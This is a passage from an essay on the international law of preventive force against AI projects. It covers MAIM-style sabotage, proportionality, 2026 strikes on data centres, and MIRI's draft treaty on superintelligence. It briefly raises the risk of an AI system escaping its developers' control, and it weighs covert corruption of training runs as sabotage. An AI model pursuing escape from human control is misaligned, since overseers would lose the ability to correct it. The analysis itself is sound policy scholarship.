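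The reply on red lines works better as strategy than as a legal argument. A vague threat may frighten a rival, but a state that claims self-defence has to identify the attack it was preventing. Even full automation would probably happen gradually, and a foreign government would have trouble telling when people had stopped checking the work.

### A prediction is not a permission

Delaney distinguishes MAIM as a forecast from MAIM as a recommendation. Whether states have a legal right to sabotage AI projects is a separate question, since they might do so without one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and could itself count as an act of war, so sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence.

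This treats a capability as an attack, which Kennedy's lawyers avoided doing over Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja also say states will act when they perceive an "imminent" threat, whereas the original paper speaks of "preventive" sabotage. "Preventive" fits the law better, because when a recursion begins, nobody has yet decided to attack anyone, and the danger may be months or years away.

They expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But they also see it as an advantage that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. Secret sabotage would do little to change customary law, because it gives other governments no legal claim to accept. Israel likewise made no legal claim when it struck the Syrian reactor in 2007.

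Secrecy also conflicts with the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may indicate whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence.

### What a strike achieves

Even if the neighbour could show an imminent armed attack and had no peaceful way to stop it, it would have to meet the other half of Webster's test, proportionality. Lawyers measure proportionality in two ways. The first compares the response with the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the court found the American operation out of proportion to a mine that had damaged one warship and killed nobody. The second compares the response with its purpose. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist, held that a defender may use more force than the attacker did if it needs that much to stop the attack.

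The neighbour has suffered no attack, so only the second comparison, between the strike and what is needed to avert the attack, can be made without guesswork. It is also safer, because almost any bombing seems small compared with an imagined catastrophe. But a strike that cannot avert the attack fails this test, however few people it kills.

A developer saves the model weights at intervals during training and can keep copies elsewhere, so a missile that destroys the chips may leave the model intact. If the model is finished, losing the chips matters little, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A strike can therefore help only while training is incomplete, and only if the company has no other site large enough to continue it.

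Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026 give some idea of how well copies protect a company. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russian forces damaged a Kyiv data centre belonging to the company Datagroup on 25 September, and that Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. A frontier training run would be harder to move than internet services, because few sites have enough chips, but an AI company could protect its weights by keeping copies at other sites.

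### How long a delay must last

A successful strike usually gives the defender more time. Delaney's threshold for successful sabotage is a delay of six months, but international law sets no figure. Delay can defeat an attack that depends on a date, such as an invasion that must start before winter. Against a capability that somebody can rebuild, delay helps only if the defender uses the time.

Suppose that in month 5 the company is one month from finishing a model that could black out the neighbour's cities, and the neighbour needs nine months to take its grid controls off the internet and repair them. If it starts now, it will finish in month 14. A strike that delays the model by six months, to month 12, leaves the cities exposed for two months, while a delay of a year protects them. If the neighbour had started in month 0, it would finish in month 9, and a three-month delay would be enough.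 A government that starts protecting itself early therefore needs less force later, and one that did nothing for five months will find it harder to justify a missile strike.

Without such a plan, the attacker has to strike again. The United States and Israel, for example, bombed Iran in June 2025 and again eight months later. Each strike might look modest on its own, but together they could amount to a permanent campaign against another country's industry. Proportionality should apply to the whole campaign, or a state could evade it by dividing a large attack into small ones.

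### Destroying a site, cutting its power or corrupting a run

The neighbour could choose between measures that cause very different amounts of harm:

| Measure | What the company loses | What it keeps | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the site | The building and chips | Copies of the weights held elsewhere | Staff, people nearby and the site's other customers |
| Cutting its power | Time, until the power returns | The chips and the weights | Other customers, and any homes or hospitals on the same supply |
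| Corrupting one run | The work done since the last sound copy | The chips and earlier copies | Probably nobody, unless the damaged model reaches users |

Destroying the data centre does the most lasting damage and is the hardest to justify. Cutting its power through a hack may be reversible, but bombing a power plant is not. If the plant also supplies a town, a neighbour trying to prevent a blackout in its own cities could cause one there.

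Of the three options, corrupting the training run harms the fewest people, though it may still breach the host state's sovereignty. It is also the least reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. This unpredictability also means saboteurs cannot be sure what effect they have had. The company might notice and go back to an earlier copy of the model, or the model might turn out just as capable and behave worse.

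Copying the weights would do less damage still. A reader of Wildeford's article suggested that theft is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft might reassure a state that fears domination and has enough chips to use the model. But it would not reduce the risk of losing control of the model, and it would give a second owner a dangerous model.

Trying sabotage before a strike can also improve the odds. In the invented numbers used earlier, a strike works 62 percent of the time in month 4 and 55 percent in month 5. Suppose that corrupting the run in month 4 works 40 percent of the time, and that the neighbour strikes in month 5 only if it fails. The combined chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55, or 73 percent, and in 40 percent of cases no strike is needed. The sabotage attempt might warn the company, which could then copy its weights to more places. But striking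 in month 4 would be the better choice only if the warning cut the later strike's chance of success from 55 percent to below about 37 percent. A government that went straight to missiles would need to explain why it expected a warning to have that large an effect.

### Iran and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The drones started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting did further damage. A strike also damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, though Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether Iran targeted it. The Intercept (2026) called these the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history.

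People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's sites there were still disrupted ten days later. According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation, Iran damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, and Amazon expected full repairs to take months. American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran. Georgia Tech describes a missile strike on a data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. It also describes an Iranian threat on 31 March to target companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

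Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. But according to an analysis in Just Security, an attacker must establish a site's role before attacking it. The law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever started the war. Under that law, a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The Lieber Institute would apply this test separately to a data centre's building, servers and data.

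No public evidence showed that any military was using the Amazon sites. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, saying the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or almost certain to use them, but that too little is public to be sure. That caution fits the evidence, although Iran's explanation suggests that Iran also did not know whether a military was using the sites.

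The same rules would apply to a strike on an AI project. Just Security notes that a data centre does not become a lawful target merely because someone once trained a military model there. After the company has finished the model and moved it, there is no longer a legal or practical reason to bomb the site.

Lawyers also disagree about how to count the harm to civilians. The United States and Israel treat a building that serves both military and civilian customers as a single target, so they do not count the loss of civilian servers inside it against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count those servers and would require the attacker to use a more precise method, such as a hack, where one would work. Under both views, inconvenience such as a day without banking apps does not count unless it leads to physical harm. Moffet and Travers point out that the software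 behind hospitals, transport and water supplies may run in the same buildings, and an attacker can seldom tell from outside what a data centre hosts.

### Russia, Ukraine and the "digital detox"

Russia's strikes on Kyiv's data centres in late September interrupted several television channels. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the strike of 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, and that the attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 households. The Russian Defence Ministry said the centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". In a statement carried by Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), it added that the centres gave Ukrainian troops high-speed internet and joked that the strikes had forced a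 "digital detox" on them.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and halted work at two. Yandex's services failed across Russia. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for Russian attacks, and that Ukraine had been trying to weaken the Russian economy by hitting infrastructure that large businesses depend on. By 23 October drones had also hit sites belonging to Sber, a bank, and VKontakte, a social network. Payments, navigation and cloud services kept failing, and experts quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought repairs could take months or years.

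Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examined the justifications on both sides. Maria Koleda (2026), writing for the pro-Russian site ANNA News, reported only their criticism that Ukraine had not shown that the Russian sites had a military use.

A data centre that handles military intelligence can be a lawful target, so Russia's claim could justify a strike, but Russia would need evidence for each building. Retaliation alone is not a justification. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine's strikes on the Yandex sites were therefore lawful only if those sites were military objectives, whatever Russia had done in Kyiv.

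Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that where a country puts its data centres in peacetime may determine the risks civilians face when fighting starts. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly advises building them far from cities. Distance protects people from the explosion, but a hospital could still lose records stored on the destroyed servers.

### Why these attacks are weak precedents

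In 2025 Wildeford wrote that governments regarded firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Within about eighteen months, Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja could cite these attacks as the change in norms they had predicted.

But all of these attacks took place in wars that had already begun, and none of the attackers claimed that a model in training was the danger. They cited the sites' support for the enemy's forces, or retaliation. Ukraine has been defending itself against a full-scale invasion since 2022, so its right to use force does not depend on anything in a data centre, and it only has to justify its choice of targets. The neighbour in the example is at peace, so it would first have to establish a right to use force and then justify its choice of target.

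Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes does not address whether Iran could lawfully use force against the Emirates and Bahrain at all, which is the question a first strike on an AI project raises. The Ukrainian strikes may have slowed Russian AI development, as Euronews' headline suggests, but this was a side effect of a war that was already lawful, and it would not justify starting one. The attacks are more useful as evidence about proportionality, because they show how far harm to civilians can spread from a few buildings.

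### Making a rival less afraid

A government that leads in AI could also try to give its rivals less reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They object that Hendrycks and Khoja, who wrote that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, never considered whether a state could earn that trust.

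A country able to dominate the world would find it difficult to convince its rivals that it would remain peaceful. A promise is credible only if breaking it would do the country more harm than good, and dominance might bring such large gains that the damage to its reputation hardly mattered. Spending money to show good faith would not help either. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is ready, so it would pay as willingly as a peaceful one. Rivals would also have to worry that a peaceful government might change once it had overwhelming power, or that voters might replace it.

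Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could limit secrecy around covert action and new AI-based weapons. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Like MAIM, this leaves the hardware exposed, but the United States would have agreed to it in advance and no bombing would be needed.

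They concede that these measures would not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse it. Real governments are likely to be less sure, and a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war. Restraint would also weaken the legal case for a strike, because it is harder to prove that a government intends to attack when it has published limits on its own models and needs to consult its legislature first.

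None of this would reassure a neighbour whose main fear is loss of control, because a promise can bind the government that makes it but not a system that has escaped from that government's laboratories. Such a neighbour would want to inspect the safeguards.

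## Triggers agreed in advance: a treaty or the Security Council

Under the Caroline test, each government picks its own threshold for acting, usually after it starts to worry about a particular rival. Governments could instead agree on a threshold before anyone crosses it, in a treaty or through the UN Security Council.

The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen articles with commentary. They intended it for the United States and China first and other states later, and they concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

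### The limit and the presumption

In the draft, superintelligence means an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, so Article IV limits the size of training runs instead, banning any that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must be reported in advance and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Other articles put large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict research that would make training more efficient.

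The ban starts at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas inspectors can count operations. They also don't know how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limit below the level where they expect the danger to begin.

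Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The coalition therefore does not have to prove what the other side means to do, which was the hardest part of Israel's case in June 2025.

### A training run takes the place of the attack

Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act pre-emptively. It authorises "protective actions", including military action, when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" prohibited work. This applies even if the actor is not a party to the treaty.

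Article XII replaces the imminent attack required by Webster and the lawyers who followed him with an imminent computation. A government could meet that condition before its model exists and without planning to attack anyone.

A published limit provides a clear trigger when a danger grows a little each month and has no obvious moment of imminence, because a run either exceeds the limit or does not. It also partly answers the objection that early strikes mostly hit harmless projects. In the invented numbers used earlier, 95 of 100 projects were harmless in month 0, but nobody had warned their owners. If governments published a limit years ahead and offered benefits to states that respected it, many harmless projects would stay below it. The projects that crossed it would then deserve more suspicion, though a government might also cross it because it denied that Washington and Beijing could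 make laws for it.

Governments discussed agreeing on triggers in advance as early as 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. In a memorandum that July, it suggested that the treaty define "armed attack" to include some of the steps that precede the use of a bomb. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so no government ever tested the idea.

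### Safeguards before and after force

If one member suspects another, Article XI gives the suspect 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force. Inspectors would have an easier job than the METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, because they would measure the size of a computation, not its effects on research.

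Article XII allows force only as a last resort. Members must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". They may not use a protective action to annex territory or overthrow a government. A state that acts must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ended, once the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the acting state decides the threat is over. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

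Some of these duties go further than Article 51, which requires only a report to the Security Council. But the protection for civilians is weaker than in present law. Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", while the law of armed conflict forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires.

The review is also weak because the Executive Council acts by consensus, so a finding against an American strike would probably need American agreement. That falls short of the outside judgment that the Nuremberg Tribunal required.

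### A run of 3 × 10^24 operations

Suppose a state outside the treaty allows a company to train a model for translation and office work. The run will take 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, released in 2024. The state has no quarrel with anyone and has announced the project. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would finish the run in about five weeks. At the draft's 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million.

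The coalition might not notice a secret run of this size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about 1,000. In this case the state has announced the run, so the evidence is credible from the first day.

The training run is three times the limit, and nobody could have authorised it, because Article I allows only members to do work that needs supervision. Under Article II, the company is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the draft treaty has no procedure for proving otherwise. The deadlines in Article XI protect only members, so a non-member state has fewer safeguards than a member that broke the treaty. Members should try sanctions first, but sanctions seldom work in five weeks, and a member could call the situation time-sensitive and bomb the data centre.

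| Question | Draft treaty | Caroline test |
|---|---|---|
| What must be happening or about to happen? | A prohibited run, which has started | An armed attack, which nobody plans |
| Must anyone prove hostile intent? | No, Article II presumes the aim | Yes, on most readings |
| Are there alternatives to force? | Sanctions and appeals, unless time is short | Yes, and nobody has tried them |
| How much force is allowed? | What is needed to stop the run | None, because there is no attack to avert |

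The strike would fail every part of the Caroline test even if the treaty allowed it. The coalition would have bombed a translation service if the model turned out to be like DeepSeek's.

### Whether the treaty could make the strike lawful

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The United States and China could promise not to condemn each other's strikes on third countries, and Article XII contains such a promise, but it would not bind an outside state that they struck. That state could still defend itself and call on its allies. An ally that belonged to the treaty would then have to break its promise either to the other treaty members or to the state under attack.

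The legal case for intervention is stronger against the treaty's own members, because states can sometimes consent to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take "action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. MIRI's draft is more carefully worded, because it explicitly names military action and bans permanent occupation.

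A member can leave on a year's notice, but it must remove or disable its large chip clusters during that year and remains exposed to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea had to obey those sanctions as a member of the United Nations, so they are not evidence that a treaty can authorise force against a state that has left it.

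The Charter is a further obstacle, since under Article 103 its obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. If the ban on force is a peremptory norm, as most lawyers think, the Vienna Convention voids the whole of any treaty that conflicts with the ban when states conclude it. An article permitting bombing could therefore invalidate the rules on chips and inspections as well.

The drafters could remove this danger by allowing only protective actions that comply with the Charter. Article X requires members to gather intelligence consistently with international law, but Article XII has no similar requirement. With that limit, Article XII would permit military force only in self-defence, with the Security Council's approval, or with the target's consent.

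Scher and colleagues would answer that self-defence already covers these cases, because superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state. If most governments signed a treaty that said so, it would be real evidence of how they understood Article 51. But a threat is not an armed attack, and the signatories could not settle the Charter's meaning for other states.

The other precedents in the draft do not settle the matter either. They include the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Stuxnet malware, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. The two governments cited earlier Security Council resolutions to justify that bombing, and Russia and China condemned it. The drafters themselves say that precedents show a measure can be carried out, which does not establish that it is lawful.

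### How well a computing limit measures danger

The limit can be too strict, as the translation model shows. The European Union also presumes that models above 10^25 operations carry systemic risk, but this presumption leads only to extra duties, and a company may argue that its model is an exception. The MIRI draft starts at a tenth of that figure, allows no such argument and can lead to an air strike.

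The limit can also be too loose. The drafters use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^24 operations today would need 10^24 next year, which is no longer above the limit. In a little over five years it would need less than 10^22 and would not be monitored. This is why the draft restricts research too. The draft also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. A run that an outside state had planned below the limit could then be above it.

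A computing limit is still a reasonable way to decide which projects to inspect, because inspecting a harmless project does little damage, but a strike needs better evidence than a limit can provide.

### Why the drafters wrote force into the treaty

Arms-control treaties usually do not mention bombing violators. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for Article XI, members take grave cases to the United Nations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left enforcement implicit too. They made it explicit partly because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, and a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

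Their colleagues, however, argue in MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) that the prize attracts some powerful actors too strongly for any threat to stop them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence. If so, members would have to use Article XII, not just threaten to. Chip controls might remove much of the need to use it. MIRI expects states outside the treaty to run short of AI chips as their existing ones wear out, because a handful of firms control the supply. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful and does not have to be justified as self-defence.

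The second reason is more persuasive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states that understand the danger may attack anyway, so the treaty should give them alternatives. Scher and colleagues add that explicit rules make abuse easier to limit. The American government kept changing its account of its 2026 war on Iran. A rule like Article XII would have required it to state, at the start or as soon as security allowed, its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other governments could then have held it to them. A treaty could keep those duties without authorising any force that the Charter forbids.

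### What the Security Council could do

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace", a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can act on any of these without an armed attack or the consent of the state concerned. A threat to the peace may be distant, and it need not be anyone's fault.

Once it has made that finding, the Council can use Chapter VII of the Charter to order sanctions and, if it considers them inadequate, to authorise force. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so they bind even states that would never sign MIRI's treaty. The decisions also prevail over other treaties. The International Court of Justice provisionally accepted this in 1992, when Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland.

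The Council has often acted against weapons that nobody had used. In January 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace. In 2004 Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep such weapons from private groups. The resolution is the closest precedent for AI because it required governments to control private actors before any particular attack was in sight, though some governments complained that the Council was making law for the whole world. The Council could require states to license training runs above a certain size. If a host state refused, the Council could order it to pause a run while inspectors examined it.

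The second precedent is the Council's determination in September 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no state had attacked another. The resolution shows how broad the idea of a threat to the peace can be. However, about 2,600 people had already died, the affected governments wanted help, and the Council did not order sanctions or authorise force, so the resolution is weak support for coercing a government that objects.

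Rivalry between its members can slow the Council down. It passed no resolution on Covid-19 until July 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over mentioning the World Health Organization. Even then, the resolution said only that the pandemic was likely to endanger peace, which is weaker than finding a threat to the peace.

### When a permanent member hosts the laboratory

On 23 September 2026 the Council held a high-level meeting on AI. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that the dangers were "real and imminent". The Council could have acted even if they were not imminent, but only with agreement among its members. Xinhua's Chinese-language report quotes Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, as saying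 that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), China called for shared global governance.

The Council has barely begun to work out how Article 39 applies to AI. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists this among five gaps in the Council's work, and finds that the permanent members do not even agree on whether to create a dedicated AI body. According to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, only four of the fifteen members joined a statement on AI and international peace in December 2025, and France was the only permanent member among them.

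A resolution under Chapter VII needs nine votes and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The United States could therefore veto any order to stop a laboratory in California, and China could do the same for one in Beijing. The General Assembly has claimed since 1950 that it can recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council, but its resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a mere threat.

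The Council is therefore most useful against a project in a country that has neither a veto nor a protector with one. The outsider with the translation model might be such a country. The treaty needs American and Chinese agreement, and if those two governments agreed, they could also ask the Council to make the limits binding on every state. They would still have to persuade Russia, Britain and France, but a binding Council decision would answer the outsider's objection about consent in a way that Article XII cannot. Members could start with something narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed at the September meeting that states first agree on rules they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

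Neither route works well against a superpower that breaks the rules itself. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that middle powers form their own coalition to prevent anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. A superpower outside that coalition would not be bound by its rules, just as the small state is not bound by MIRI's. Scher and colleagues mention another option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Each government would have consented in advance to the other's use of the switch, and neither would need to bomb anything.
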